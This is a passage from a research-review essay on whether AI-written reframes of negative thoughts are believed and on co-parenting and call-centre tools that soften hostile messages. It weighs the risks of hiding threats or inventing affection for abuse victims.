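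The participants were 15,531 visitors to the website of the charity Mental Health America, some of them aged 13. The negative emotion became less intense for 67%, and 65% said the tool helped them overcome the thought. Because the participants had come to the site for their own reasons and with their own troubles, the results are better evidence about ordinary use than a laboratory study with paid volunteers would be.

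The randomised comparisons, however, were between versions of the tool, so they show which version works better but not how many of the 67% would have calmed down anyway after a few minutes of writing. In one comparison, people who could keep asking for further suggestions had a 24% greater reduction in emotional intensity. People who asked for actionable reframes also did better than those who asked for empathic or personal ones. But they chose the type themselves, and people who ask for a next step may be more likely to have a problem they can act on.

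The tool worked less well for men, people with less education and adolescents. It also worked less well for people struggling with hopelessness or loneliness than for those with problems at work or as parents. This roughly fits the idea that reframes work best on a particular event. Someone who has had a bad week at work can find facts that count against a bleak thought about it, whereas a hopeless person may already have an answer to each such fact.

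After seeing the adolescents' results, the researchers made the suggestions simpler and more casual, which raised helpfulness ratings by 14% among 13- and 14-year-olds. Some may have struggled with the original wording. The ratings don't show whether they also found the simpler version easier to believe.

### Twenty-eight people read their own stories rewritten

*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) studied far fewer people in much more depth. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, 27 of them graduate students, each spent about an hour on a video call. They wrote for 10 to 15 minutes about something stressful in their lives, exploring their deepest feelings about it, and then rated their emotions. GPT-4o rewrote each story in the first person, as if the participant had written it. Participants read the new version and rated their emotions again. Then they talked through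 the text, highlighting, striking out or editing any part they wanted.

The prompt had GPT-4o follow steps much like those in a thought record. The model listed the main thoughts and feelings, named any distortions, questioned whether the thoughts were accurate and looked for the writer's values. It then had to write a "more positive, motivating" text that kept the essence of the original. Participants saw only this final text. Under the same procedure, Ruth would have read an alternative thought without seeing the evidence for and against the old one.

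An example in the prompt shows how much the model was allowed to change. Someone writes that they don't feel their research has any meaning. The approved rewrite drops this complaint and says they can look for "meaningful experiences and connections" in daily life while pursuing their professional goals.

These were the average changes from just before reading the rewrite to just after:

| Rating | Average change | Participants |
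|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 61% lower |
| Intensity of the emotion (up to 10) | −1.39 | 75% lower |
| Positive emotions (1 to 5) | +0.05 | 32% higher, 29% lower |
| The text represents my aspired self (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 54% higher |
| The text represents my current self (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 68% lower |
| I identify the text as my own writing (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 79% lower |

Most participants felt less bad after reading the rewrite, but their positive emotions stayed about the same on average. The drop in negative feeling is hard to attribute to the rewrite, because Yang and colleagues had no comparison group who wrote about their stress without getting one. Participants gave their "before" ratings right after dwelling on something painful, when they probably felt worse than usual, and some of that feeling would have faded on its own.

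Participants were mostly accurate in reporting much less ownership of the text, since GPT-4o wrote it. The fall in the "current self" rating is more interesting because it suggests that many people did not recognise themselves in a first-person account of their own trouble.

A person can reject a reframe without disbelieving it. One participant called the reframes "understandable and valid, but it's not a way in which I process", which accepts the content but rejects the voice. Other participants might have had the opposite reaction, but the questionnaire could not show this because it had no question about whether they believed the reframe.

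The rise in the "aspired self" rating doesn't count as uptake either. One participant said the text made it clearer that "this is the person that I want to be", but a reader can say this while thinking that almost none of the text is true of them yet.

### "Empty talk" and side projects

One man wrote about being unable to visit his family because of his visa status. The model's reframe was, "I can find ways to stay connected and supported." He called this "empty talk" and found it invalidating.

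The sentence is not exactly false, since he could presumably phone home. But he had written about something outside his control, and the rewrite made it about what he could do. He also said the text gave him unrealistic expectations and made him feel inadequate, because it implied there were steps he could take when there weren't.

He said it would have comforted him to hear, "You've already done very well; you've tried your best." That would have acknowledged his effort without making the visa problem sound any better. Another participant had a similar reaction to the positivity and said it made "my dark side seem even darker".

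A second man, a graduate student, got little enjoyment from his research or his internship search. His rewrite included a suggestion to explore side projects, which he liked at once. He had done a lot of them as an undergraduate and remembered being much happier then.

GPT-4o had no information about his undergraduate years, so the suggestion was as much a guess as the one about staying connected, but he had a memory that supported it. He supplied the evidence himself, as Ruth did with her list of ten deadlines. His reaction is probably the closest thing to uptake in the study, although nobody checked whether he started a side project or still liked the idea a week later.

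Participants could edit the text after they had filled in the questionnaires, and they gave reasons for their changes:

- One objected to a sentence in which they would "commit" to embracing their identity. They did not feel sure enough to say that aloud.
- Another corrected a description of an afternoon spent catching up with someone, because the model had misinterpreted what they wrote.
- A participant who felt cut off from academic life changed a line about joining online forums and local meetups, which they would never have phrased that way.
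- A fourth changed a line about breaking work into smaller goals, which struck them as the usual advice.

Only one of these people objected mainly to style. The others objected to a promise they weren't ready to make, a mistake about what happened, and advice that could have gone to anyone. The scores are for the text before these changes, so participants might have recognised themselves more readily in the corrected version.

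One woman objected that GPT-4o's rewrite had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". She had described the obstacles she faced and a worry that lasted until the very last moment, and the model reduced this to a story with a happy ending. For her, the tension was the essence of the story, though GPT-4o had arguably followed its instructions, since the outcome was the same in both versions.

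### Who is "I"?

Participants disagreed about whether the first-person wording helped. Some found it made the suggestions feel like their own thoughts. A student from a conservative country, who had met judgmental mental health professionals, said he didn't feel judged by a text that sounded like him. Others felt that the model was putting words in their mouths. One woman asked "Why are you trying to be me?" about a passage she disliked, in which "I" resolved to carry out a plan, though she accepted other parts of her rewrite.

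Yang and colleagues sort these reactions by the role people gave the text. Some treated it as a mirror of their thoughts, some as another self that was more positive or capable, and some as a separate party giving advice. The text felt most like a mirror when it stayed close to what the person already thought, which fits Swann's theory of self-verification.

Much of what people valued in the mirror was having their feelings restated accurately, which is closer to validation than to reframing because the meaning stays the same. One participant was struck by the model's use of "often" in restating a feeling, because it captured a grey area that an absolute statement would have missed. This person felt heard, and said that being understood already made the problem seem smaller. Some of the drop in negative emotion may therefore have come from restating the problem, and the study can't separate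 that effect from the effect of the new perspective.

Several participants would have preferred "you" in suggestions that went further. One said that "You've come this far" would be easier to accept than the same thought in the first person. This makes sense, because "you" leaves people free to disagree with a new view, while "I" presents it as one they already hold. Someone who doesn't hold it may spend their effort correcting that claim.

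Some participants objected to an AI writing the reframes, regardless of the pronoun it used. One said that praise from someone whose opinion they cared about could sink in somewhat, but not praise from a stranger, and still less from an AI, "because it doesn't think". Better wording would be unlikely to change that person's mind.

These findings come from a small group of well-educated young people, none of whom reported a current diagnosis or treatment for a mental health condition. They also had instructions to leave out highly sensitive details, so the model did not have the whole story. People with severe depression might reject such texts more strongly or find them more of a relief. The model was prompted to write something more positive and motivating, which partly explains complaints that the result was "too optimistic or fluffy." A newer model with a better prompt might have avoided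 the happy ending, but it would still have had no information about the side projects.

### A chatbot that leaves the reframing to the user

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) tried an approach closer to Socratic questioning. Their chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4o, took 100 employees of a large US technology company through 11 questions about a stressful situation at work. It could acknowledge an answer or ask for more detail, but it was instructed not to give advice or supply a reframe.

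The first seven questions covered the situation, the most troubling thought, and the feelings and behaviour that followed. The last four asked the user to reconsider, starting with whether the trigger "justifies the intensity of your thoughts and feelings". The woman who saw her husband with someone else would probably have answered yes and quit. Because this question came eighth, people could at least tell their story first.

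On average, people spent 23 minutes on the conversation. Their rating of how stressful the situation was fell modestly, from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. Their scores on a questionnaire about whether the stress could help them learn and grow or was simply harmful rose from 20.7 to 22.4, towards the more favourable view. Their ratings of how demanding the situation was, and of their ability to cope with it, did not change significantly.

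The second questionnaire measures a belief about the person's own situation, so it is more direct evidence of uptake than a mood rating. But the chatbot had just asked participants to treat the problem as a challenge and look for opportunities in it, so they may have given the answers that seemed expected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used software to analyse the conversations and found that people's messages became less negative towards the end. This is weak evidence, because by then the chatbot was asking for positive perspectives.

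Some of the reframes people wrote for themselves are better evidence. One employee, who was overwhelmed and angry at unsupportive colleagues, concluded, "I need to consider I am burnt out on the role". A model instructed to be warm would be unlikely to suggest that. This is less comfortable than thinking "my colleagues let me down", but it may be more useful, since the employee could ask for a transfer or a break. Another employee, who dreaded presenting to customers in a second language, decided to use automatic captions and plan pauses for questions.

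The method did not suit everyone. The employee who thought of the captions also disliked reliving the situation for a bot after already explaining it to the team. Someone else complained that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and wanted a solution, although the other team had already shown otherwise. One person got plenty of validation but wanted to be challenged more.

The study had no comparison group or follow-up. It included only people who finished, so it has no data from those who gave up halfway, perhaps because they were irritated or upset. The average user also had to type more than 280 words, which is a lot for someone who only wants a kinder sentence.

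### Are the model's reframes better than a person's?

In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4's reframes with those of people trained in reappraisal, across four studies with 3,740 participants. Readers rated GPT-4's reframes higher. When the researchers offered the human writers an incentive to do better, the writers spent longer on the task, but their reframes still got lower ratings than GPT-4's. Telling readers that a reframe came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, though they still rated GPT-4's reframes as more effective.

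In part of this work, people wrote reframes for six invented situations, and other people judged the reframes. *Different types of positive rethinking*, which describes the same project, gives the example of a friend who rejects your gift, where you might tell yourself that the friend has an allergy. A rater can enjoy this as a clever and kind explanation, since the friend doesn't exist and nobody can check. If it were your own friend, you would know whether they had an allergy.

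In the most convincing comparison, participants described their own troubles, received a reframe in real time from GPT-4 or a person, and rated it. They knew the facts, so they could have marked down a reframe that didn't fit, but GPT-4's reframes were rated higher here too. The ratings only measured how effective the reframe seemed at that moment.

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five further studies of everyday emotional support, in which AI messages matched and sometimes beat human ones, depending on the emotional context. Specific, actionable guidance improved messages from both sources, which agrees with what Sharma's team found among people who asked for actionable reframes. But the person has to be able to act on the guidance, as the case of the man with the visa problem illustrates.

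Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these high ratings in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They divided supportive replies into ten tactics, such as validating, paraphrasing, giving advice, reappraising and asking questions, and compared how people and models used them to answer Reddit posts.

Readers again rated the models' replies as more empathic, but most of those replies followed the same outline. They paraphrased the problem and validated the feeling, then gave advice and information, with some encouragement or reappraisal along the way. In the first study, 83% to 90% of replies from three models followed this outline, compared with 40% of replies from people with a background in psychology. In a second set, 60% to 83% of replies from newer models followed it, compared with 6% of the popular human comments on the same posts.

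The outline puts validation before reappraisal, the order that research on dismissal tentatively favours, but a reply can follow it and still be much the same whoever is asking. In the first study, the models asked questions in 1% to 11% of their replies, so they mostly advised people without finding out more. None of their replies mentioned a similar experience, which a model could not honestly do, while 68% of the popular Reddit comments did.

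Raters usually read such a reply only once. Someone who talks to a chatbot about their troubles every evening will see the same structure many times, and may come to read "It's understandable that you feel this way" as a routine opening. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test this, but the participant who had seen the advice about smaller goals before was already close to reacting this way.

There is also some evidence that models misjudge serious situations. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) studied replies that are meant to be positive but don't match the person's distress. They call a reply dismissive if it brushes the feeling aside, minimising if it plays the problem down with generic advice, and unrealistic if it promises too much, such as telling someone who has failed a test three times that everything will "magically work out" if they believe in themselves.

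Researchers compared human and model replies to 745 Reddit posts. On posts about grief and anxiety, trained annotators marked 15.4% of the model's replies as dismissive, compared with 7.0% of the human ones. On posts about milder problems, 56.8% of the human replies were minimising, compared with 19.4% of the model's. Annotators tended to find the model's replies more comforting for mild problems and the human replies more comforting for severe ones.

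These figures warrant a good deal of caution. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is much smaller than the models behind popular chatbots, and a current model might do much better. The annotators often disagreed about the severe cases, and some of the published percentages don't add up. None of the people who wrote the posts judged the replies. An annotator may object to a reply that a grieving person would find comforting, or approve of one that endorses a doubtful account of events.

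Almajed and ALdayel also trained two somewhat larger models on replies with either strong or weak emotional reactions. Training on strong reactions led to more minimising, according to an automatic classifier that made many mistakes. If the result holds up, a model that reacts more warmly may also be more likely to play a problem down.

Some researchers evaluate reframes without testing them on readers. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to change how a person explains a bad event. Another model scored the results, and experts reviewed the scores. By their criteria, a good reframe moves the cause away from the person and makes it temporary and limited. For example, someone who blames a missing pay rise on their lack of talent might blame the company's budget instead.

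That could be a relief, but it could also be wrong, because the model hasn't seen the budget. It would also make Ruth lose sight of her own part in the late report. Zhou and colleagues do not expect a single reading to change much. They write that lasting change depends on people repeatedly putting the new explanation into their own words.

### What people still believe later

Few of these measurements assess anything close to belief. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* measures belief directly by having participants rate how believable a negative thought seems after a single reply. The researchers drafted the replies with AI and then corrected them so they could compare styles that chatbots tend to mix, such as validation and Socratic questioning. But participants rate the thought immediately, and it comes from a scenario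 the researchers supplied, so they can easily stop believing it and still believe negative thoughts about their own failures.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people had one conversation with a chatbot that tried to reframe their beliefs about a breakup. Their distress fell, and the reduction lasted until the follow-up. The effect was about three times the average in a review of 415 trials of single-session treatments. An exploratory analysis suggested that part of the effect came from insight people gained during the session.

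Insight is promising because it implies that people left with a different understanding of what had happened. But people reported the insight themselves, and a flattering story about an ex-partner can feel like insight too. The chatbot also held a conversation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a sentence that appears when someone presses a button.

The same paper cites a less encouraging study of 12 digital single-session treatments for depression. Nearly all of them brought immediate improvement, but only two still showed a benefit after four weeks. The 67% on the Mental Health America website and the lower negative emotions in Yang and colleagues' study were also same-day results, so those benefits may or may not have lasted.

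*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined trials of longer programmes, which measure symptoms after weeks of use. It found that chatbot users had less depression than control groups at the end of treatment (d = 0.40, from ten studies with 1,301 people), but practically the same level of anxiety (eight studies with 1,161 people).

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed university students who used a conversational AI had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI also used it more. The researchers, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, think such tools are best suited to supplementing other care or to early intervention.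 They assessed the students again three months after treatment ended, but even a lasting benefit would not show that anyone had accepted a reframe, because a programme that long includes so much besides reframing.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on what the client wants to change. The researchers assigned 185 adults to this chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. The groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety, though the researchers say a larger and longer trial might find a difference.

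Sorted by what the researchers measured, the results look like this:

| Measure | Main results | What they say about uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Preference or perceived quality | People prefer empathic or specific reframes (*Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*) and rate GPT-4's above trained people's (Li and colleagues) | Very little; the rater is sometimes not the person with the problem |
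| Mood or stress straight afterwards | Better for most people (*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*; Yang and colleagues) and slightly better on average (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Little; none of these results comes from a comparison with people who had no reframe |
| Belief or recognition straight afterwards | A kinder view of one's own stress (Bhattacharjee and colleagues); a text that seems less like oneself (Yang and colleagues) | Something, but neither study asked whether people believed a particular reframe |
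| Distress at a later date | Still lower after one conversation about a breakup (*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*) | The most, especially with the finding on insight, though distress can fall without a change of belief |

The two results on belief differ, possibly because the tools worked differently. The employees in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study wrote their own reframes and came away with a slightly better view of their stress, while the students in Yang and colleagues' study received finished reframes and mostly did not recognise themselves in them. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different people and questions, but it fits the therapists' preference for letting clients reach the alternative thought themselves.

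A direct test would not be hard to run. People like Ruth would rate how strongly they believe "I'm a complete failure" and how strongly they believe the reframe before reading it, just after, and some weeks later, preferably after another missed deadline. Some would get the model's reframe, some would use the model's questions to write their own, and some would only write about what happened. The last group matters most because without it, researchers couldn't tell whether people had taken in the reframe or a bad mood had just passed.

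## When the hostile words come from someone else

Ruth can check a kind sentence about herself against what she remembers of her week, and believing it would help her. The father who gets the text about Ben's inhaler has no similar way to check it, because it is about what Ben's mother thinks and intends to do. If software makes her sound friendly and he believes it, he has accepted something false, which could harm him.

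Products that soften other people's words are already on sale. They differ in what they change, whose permission they need and what happens to the original.

### A filter on the reader's phone

BestInterest is an app for separated parents who have to stay in touch about their children. Its founder, Sol Kennedy, describes it in Karen Covy's podcast interview *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace*. During his divorce, the sound of a message arriving at bedtime made his heart race. He hired a former coworker to read the messages for him and later built the app to do the same job.

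By default, the app rewrites a co-parent's message in what Kennedy calls "mediator voice". In his example, one parent writes that the other is always late and so needs reminding to pick up the kids from soccer at 3 p.m. The other parent reads only that Sol would like them to pick up the kids at 3 p.m. The app shows that there is more to the message, and the user can open the original at any time, perhaps with a friend or therapist.

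This is closer to a neutral rewrite than a warm one. The third person also helps because it shows the reader that the message is being reported, which makes them less likely to take the wording as the sender's own.

The sender doesn't have to agree to any of this. In "solo mode", the app intercepts the co-parent's ordinary text messages and sends the user's replies as texts. Kennedy says the co-parent will never know, and that this is especially helpful in cases of domestic abuse. That is a fair point, since an abusive ex-partner is unlikely to agree to have the abuse filtered. But the ex-partner will then believe that the user has read the messages in full.

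An example from a second interview, Kids First Co-Parenting's *Pioneering Co-Parent Communication*, shows why that matters. An angry parent demands that the other arrive at 7 a.m. "or I'm taking you to court". Kennedy says the filtered version would ask the other parent to pick up the kids at 9 a.m. He probably misspoke about the time, but he seems to have dropped the threat on purpose, since he adds that parents get such threats "on the daily". A parent who gets one every day may learn nothing from another, but for a parent who has never had one, it could be the most important part of the message. A parent who sees only a note that there is more to read can't tell whether the rest is a threat or an insult.

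Users can also limit notifications to one a day. Kennedy says the software reviews every message and lets emergencies, such as a child in hospital, through at once. The text about Ben's inhaler is harder to recognize as urgent because it opens with an insult and sounds like a complaint about something that has already happened, but Ben may need the inhaler that night. Software faults can also block alerts. According to BestInterest's App Store page, one update fixed a fault "that was silencing alerts for some users".

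Kennedy acknowledges some of these limits. He told Covy that the AI isn't perfect and won't catch everything. In a 2025 *Show HN* post, written as solfox, he said AI has as much potential to create harm or false information as to protect people.

The evidence that the app helps comes mostly from the company. Kennedy says he hears every week from a parent who calls it life-saving. When Covy asked whether parents also communicated better outside the app, Kennedy said he had no particular data.

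In an independent study, the Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information*, 30 divorce mediators role-played high-conflict exchanges on nine similar apps, not including BestInterest. On average, they rated most apps between "poor" and "fair", and were less enthusiastic about such apps after trying them. The researchers state that no data are available on whether parenting apps work. Their own study could not provide any because the mediators were acting and had no real ex-partner to fear.

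### The same words in a calmer voice

In February 2026, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank (2026) launched SoftVoice, a system for call centres that changes a caller's tone but not their words. It analyses features of the caller's voice, such as pitch and intensity, and converts an aggressive tone into a calmer one before the operator hears it. Abuse by customers is such a problem in call centres that Japan has a word for it, *kasuhara*. SoftBank was already working on the idea in 2024 under the name "Emotion Canceling".

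If the mother's message went through a system like this, the father would still hear her call him pathetic and say that Ben had no inhaler and that she might take him to court. He would lose only some of the anger in her voice, a much smaller loss than a missing threat. But tone can carry information too. An operator who hears "I know when your shift ends" may use the caller's voice to decide whether to alert security.

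SoftBank reports that in its own tests during development, the system lowered an index of perceived anger by more than 30%, with no measurable harm to call quality or to the time operators spent on calls. The index measures how angry the voices sounded, and SoftBank infers from it that operators would feel less stress. The system also records calls and can play automated warnings to abusive callers. In its announcement, SoftBank doesn't say whether the recordings keep the caller's real voice, which an operator might need when reporting a threat. It also doesn't mention giving operators or callers a choice about using the system.

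An operator usually doesn't need to know how furious a caller is, because the next call will be from someone else, but the father has to face the mother at the next handover, so he needs to know how angry she is.

### Suggestions the sender can refuse

A third design acts on the message before it is sent. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. In some of the chats, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a language model now several generations old.

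At every other turn, the assistant held back the sender's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one validated the partner's view without agreeing with it, and one was more polite. A validating version might include "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The sender could choose an alternative, edit it or send the original.

Argyle and colleagues report that senders accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two thirds. Elsewhere they report that senders replaced 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798, and they do not explain the difference. The true acceptance rate is therefore uncertain, but people clearly used many of the suggestions.

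The benefits went mainly to the sender's partner. When the assistant had stepped in at least once, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling heard and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to listen to political opponents and respect their views, and about 6 points higher in chats that ran to the full planned length. Senders' willingness rose by a similar amount, but they didn't rate the conversation any better. The assistant didn't change anyone's views on gun laws. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

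The researchers also found that the rewrites kept to the same topics as the originals. This is a looser test than whether they kept the same meaning. For example, "I will take you to court" and "I'd hate for us to end up in court" are on the same topic but don't mean the same thing.

A later study, *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025), found a similar pattern. It used a language model to vary the tone, the reasons given and the willingness to compromise in political messages. Together, these changes made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely, again without changing political attitudes.

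Neither study was about abuse. The people in the gun experiment were strangers who had no power over each other and could leave. Many did, and only 44% were in chats that reached the planned length. The assistant also stepped in on a schedule, whether or not a message was hostile.

Co-parenting apps now offer something similar. According to AppClose's *How do I use Co Parent Assist while messaging*, when the software flags a message as potentially harmful, the sender can send it anyway, edit it or ask for a safer version. OurFamilyWizard says its optional Writing Assistant doesn't change a message's meaning or delete important details. Companies can't take that for granted, as Apple's writing tools showed.

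| | BestInterest | SoftVoice | Assistant tested by Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The words the recipient sees first | The sound of the caller's voice | The sender's draft, if the sender agrees |
| Who chooses | The recipient; in solo mode the sender doesn't know | The employer who installs it | The sender, message by message |
| What happens to the original | The app saves it, and the recipient can open it | The words survive; SoftBank does not specify whether the original voice does | The sender sees it, but the partner gets only the version the sender chose |
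| Evidence of benefit | The founder's account and users' reviews | The company's own tests of perceived anger | A randomised experiment with strangers |

### Removing an insult, removing a threat, adding affection

Software can make a message kinder by removing an insult, removing a threat or adding affection, and these changes affect the reader very differently.

The neutral rewrite of the mother's text removed only the insult, so the father lost little information. Over a year of such rewrites he could miss more, because he wouldn't notice if the insults were becoming more frequent or more vicious.

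Abuse can also build up without many insults. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that research on online abuse has focused on single toxic sentences, while abuse in relationships often develops over many messages and events. They used a language model to write artificial conversations, based partly on patterns in 410 official reviews of domestic killings and related deaths. In one conversation, a man tells a woman on her way to work to send a photo proving she is on the bus. When she says she can't take one in a crowd, he tells her to share her location instead and calls all this "asking for basic respect".

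A filter could go wrong here by removing the pressure that showed what the request was for, though Lyu and colleagues did not test any filters. It might produce "James would like you to share your location," which is calm and brief and sounds like an ordinary arrangement.

Removing a threat removes information about what the sender may do next. If the father knows about the threat of court, he can see a solicitor, keep a record of handovers or make sure he never forgets the inhaler again. The mother may be bluffing, but software can't determine that from her text. A tool could leave out the menace and keep the content: "She says she will go to court if this happens again." With a threat of violence, even a summary is risky, because the police may need the exact words and the reader may recognise something in them that the software doesn't.

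Unlike a deletion, adding affection invents a feeling, as the warm rewrite did with "I know how much you love Ben". A deletion can also mislead the father, but what remains still comes from her. If a notice told him there was more to the message, he would know about a deletion, but not that part of what he had already read was made up. He might thank her for being so understanding, which would confuse her. If she had been violent towards him, the invented affection might lead him to agree to meet her alone.

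Some cases are borderline. Kennedy's filter turns "I demand" into "would like", which adds a little courtesy the angry parent didn't show. Peaceful CoParenting Messenger, another app, advertises a "Kindness Filter" that changes nasty messages into "kind, productive co-parenting messages". The company doesn't explain how this works, so "kind" could mean anything from polite to affectionate.

The senders in the gun experiment could refuse to say that they saw how much their partner cared, and a parent in family therapy can reject a relational reframe. But if a filter on the father's phone rewrites the mother's messages, she can't reject the new wording.

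### People who explain aggression away

Even without software, some people who live with an aggressive partner find kinder meanings for what the partner does. Goodfriend and Arriaga (2018), in *Cognitive Reframing of Intimate Partner Aggression*, explain this as a way to resolve a contradiction. The person believes that their partner loves them, but the partner hurts them. If the person can't or won't leave, they can reduce this conflict by deciding that the aggression was minor, was their own fault or was not really aggression.

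In an earlier study by Arriaga, adults at a community college answered questions about what their partners had done during conflicts. Some who were highly committed to the relationship reported that their partner had kicked them or beaten them up, but they described it as "just joking around".

Goodfriend and Arriaga illustrate other reinterpretations with interviews from 2001 and 2002, when they spoke to 27 women at a domestic violence shelter in Indiana:

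- Five women blamed themselves. One whose partner had kicked her in the stomach, putting her in hospital, said she supposed she hadn't cleaned the house properly.
- Four named alcohol as the cause of a particularly violent incident.
- Two attributed the aggression to their partner's experiences in the military. One of them said, "It wasn't that he wanted to hurt me".
- Another woman said that her partner had thrown things at her, kicked her and hit her daughter, but that she had been lucky because he had not hit her.

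Some of these explanations may be partly true, since drinking and trauma are both linked to violence. Like good reframes, they make the facts easier to bear, but also make it easier to stay with someone who is still dangerous.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes related research by Arriaga, Christine Daly and Nicole Capezza on how much aggression people will accept. People seemed to redraw their limits mainly because they wanted their current relationship to work. Men were more tolerant of aggression than women in almost every study, perhaps because they were reluctant to see themselves as victims.

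*The Invisible Harm of Downplaying a Romantic Partner's Aggression*, also by Arriaga and colleagues, describes how playing down the aggression may protect and prolong the relationship, which exposes the victim to more harm in the long term. Even without physical violence, such aggression predicts unhappiness and distress. Goodfriend and Arriaga add that victims sometimes don't realize their partner is the source of their distress.

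A warm rewrite could make this worse. A person already inclined to think "he's only worried about me" would read exactly that excuse on their phone, apparently from him. The rewrite could also hide the evidence that might change their mind. Goodfriend and Arriaga suggest that people may stop justifying aggression once it escalates so far that they can no longer deny it. If software makes every message equally mild, the reader may not see the escalation.

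This is an argument by analogy, because none of these researchers studied rewriting software. Their findings also mostly concern people committed to a current partner, whereas most users of a co-parenting app have left theirs and may not want to think well of them. The danger is probably greatest for people still in the relationship or thinking of going back. Goodfriend and Arriaga note that committed people are more likely to return after leaving temporarily.

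Two reviews on BestInterest's App Store page suggest that a filter can lead people to see hostile messages either as abuse or as an attempt to communicate. One mother wrote that the app gave her the confidence to identify her ex-partner's messages as "abusive and unacceptable". Another user wrote that it was as if the app understood that "beneath the anger, there's just the need to communicate". The developer thanked the second user and said this was exactly what the company had hoped to achieve. The second user may be right about their own co-parent, but the same belief could be dangerous for someone whose ex-partner wants to frighten them.

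### When it helps to stay worried

Psychologists who study reappraisal have found a similar problem outside abusive relationships. In 2013, Allison Troy and her colleagues published a study of 170 people who had recently been through stressful events. They measured how well each person could use reappraisal to feel less sad during a film. The people who were better at this were less depressed than the others if their stress was largely beyond their control, but more depressed if they could do something about it.

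One explanation is that people who feel better about a problem have less reason to solve it, but the study was correlational, so it can't establish this. Ford and Troy argued more broadly in a 2019 review that reappraisal can have downsides even when it succeeds, because unpleasant emotions sometimes push people to act.

The father can't control the mother's contempt, so he probably loses nothing useful if he stops being upset about the word "pathetic". He has some control over whether Ben has his inhaler and whether the dispute reaches court, so a rewrite that stops him worrying about those could leave him worse off. As a rough rule, a filter can safely reduce distress about things the reader can't change, but should leave in anything the reader may need to act on.

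Threats of violence are harder to classify this way. A woman can't control whether her ex-partner threatens her, but she can change the locks, tell the school or call the police, and fear may prompt her to act. She may plan better, though, if she isn't reading threats all day. Troy's study doesn't show how much fear is enough to prompt action.

### The case for reading less abuse

Defenders of filters can reply that the alternative is often to read every hostile message, since parents who share the care of a child can't simply block each other. Irving (2024), in *Post-Separation Parenting Apps in the Context of Family Violence*, cites a survey that followed 309 women who had left an abusive partner. Only 11.5% had experienced no abuse since leaving, and about half were still experiencing it at the three-year mark. Mothers were over-represented among the women abused most often.

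For someone in that position, reading fewer insults is a benefit in itself, so a filter can do some good even if it doesn't change how they see the sender. The parent can deal with the 3 p.m. pickup, carry on with the afternoon and read the rest of the message when the children are asleep.

Irving offers some evidence that apps can limit abuse in this way. She analysed survey answers from 33 mothers who had experienced abusive, controlling or violent behaviour through a parenting app. The app had done more good than harm for 24 of them. It had deterred or recorded abuse and helped them set limits on contact. The nine mothers for whom it had done more harm had been separated for longer (an average of 6.9 years, compared with 3), and reported more fear and more misuse of the app by the other parent.

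The 24 to 9 split probably makes the apps look better than they are. Irving included only mothers who were still using an app, which left out those who had given up in frustration or fear. App developers also helped recruit participants. The study was about parenting apps in general, few of which control language, so it supports keeping records and limiting contact more than rewriting.

The main harms to the nine mothers were manipulation and false accounts of events. A tone filter would do little about those, because a parent can manipulate and lie in polite language.

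An abusive parent can also use the protective features to obstruct the other parent. One reviewer of Peaceful CoParenting Messenger called it "a controlling narcissist's dream app". The reviewer's co-parent had restricted messages to ready-made phrases, limited their length and imposed a waiting period between them, so one simple exchange could take several days. This is only one complaint, and the co-parent might tell the story differently.

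Delays carry a further risk. Covy asked Kennedy whether an angry parent who got no reply would become angrier. Kennedy agreed that some "might be thrown into a rage", but thought they would get used to it over time. He may be right about most of them. With a violent ex-partner, though, the period of that rage may be the most dangerous, and a user who gets one filtered notification a day would see very little of what the ex-partner was writing. The Australian National University researchers advise people experiencing family violence to consider whether blocking messages would put them at greater risk.

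### What a court would see

Keeping the original message solves part of the problem. Many parents use co-parenting apps because they expect to need evidence, and the University of East Anglia's *Co-parenting Apps* notes that some local judges order parents to use them. According to the Australian National University, judges tend to prefer parents' raw messages to ones written with AI's help.

Not every app has preserved the original words. When the Australian researchers tested Divvito, which could turn explicit language into emoticons, its report for use in court contained the emoticons instead of the words. A judge would know that somebody had been rude, but not whether they had sworn or made a threat.

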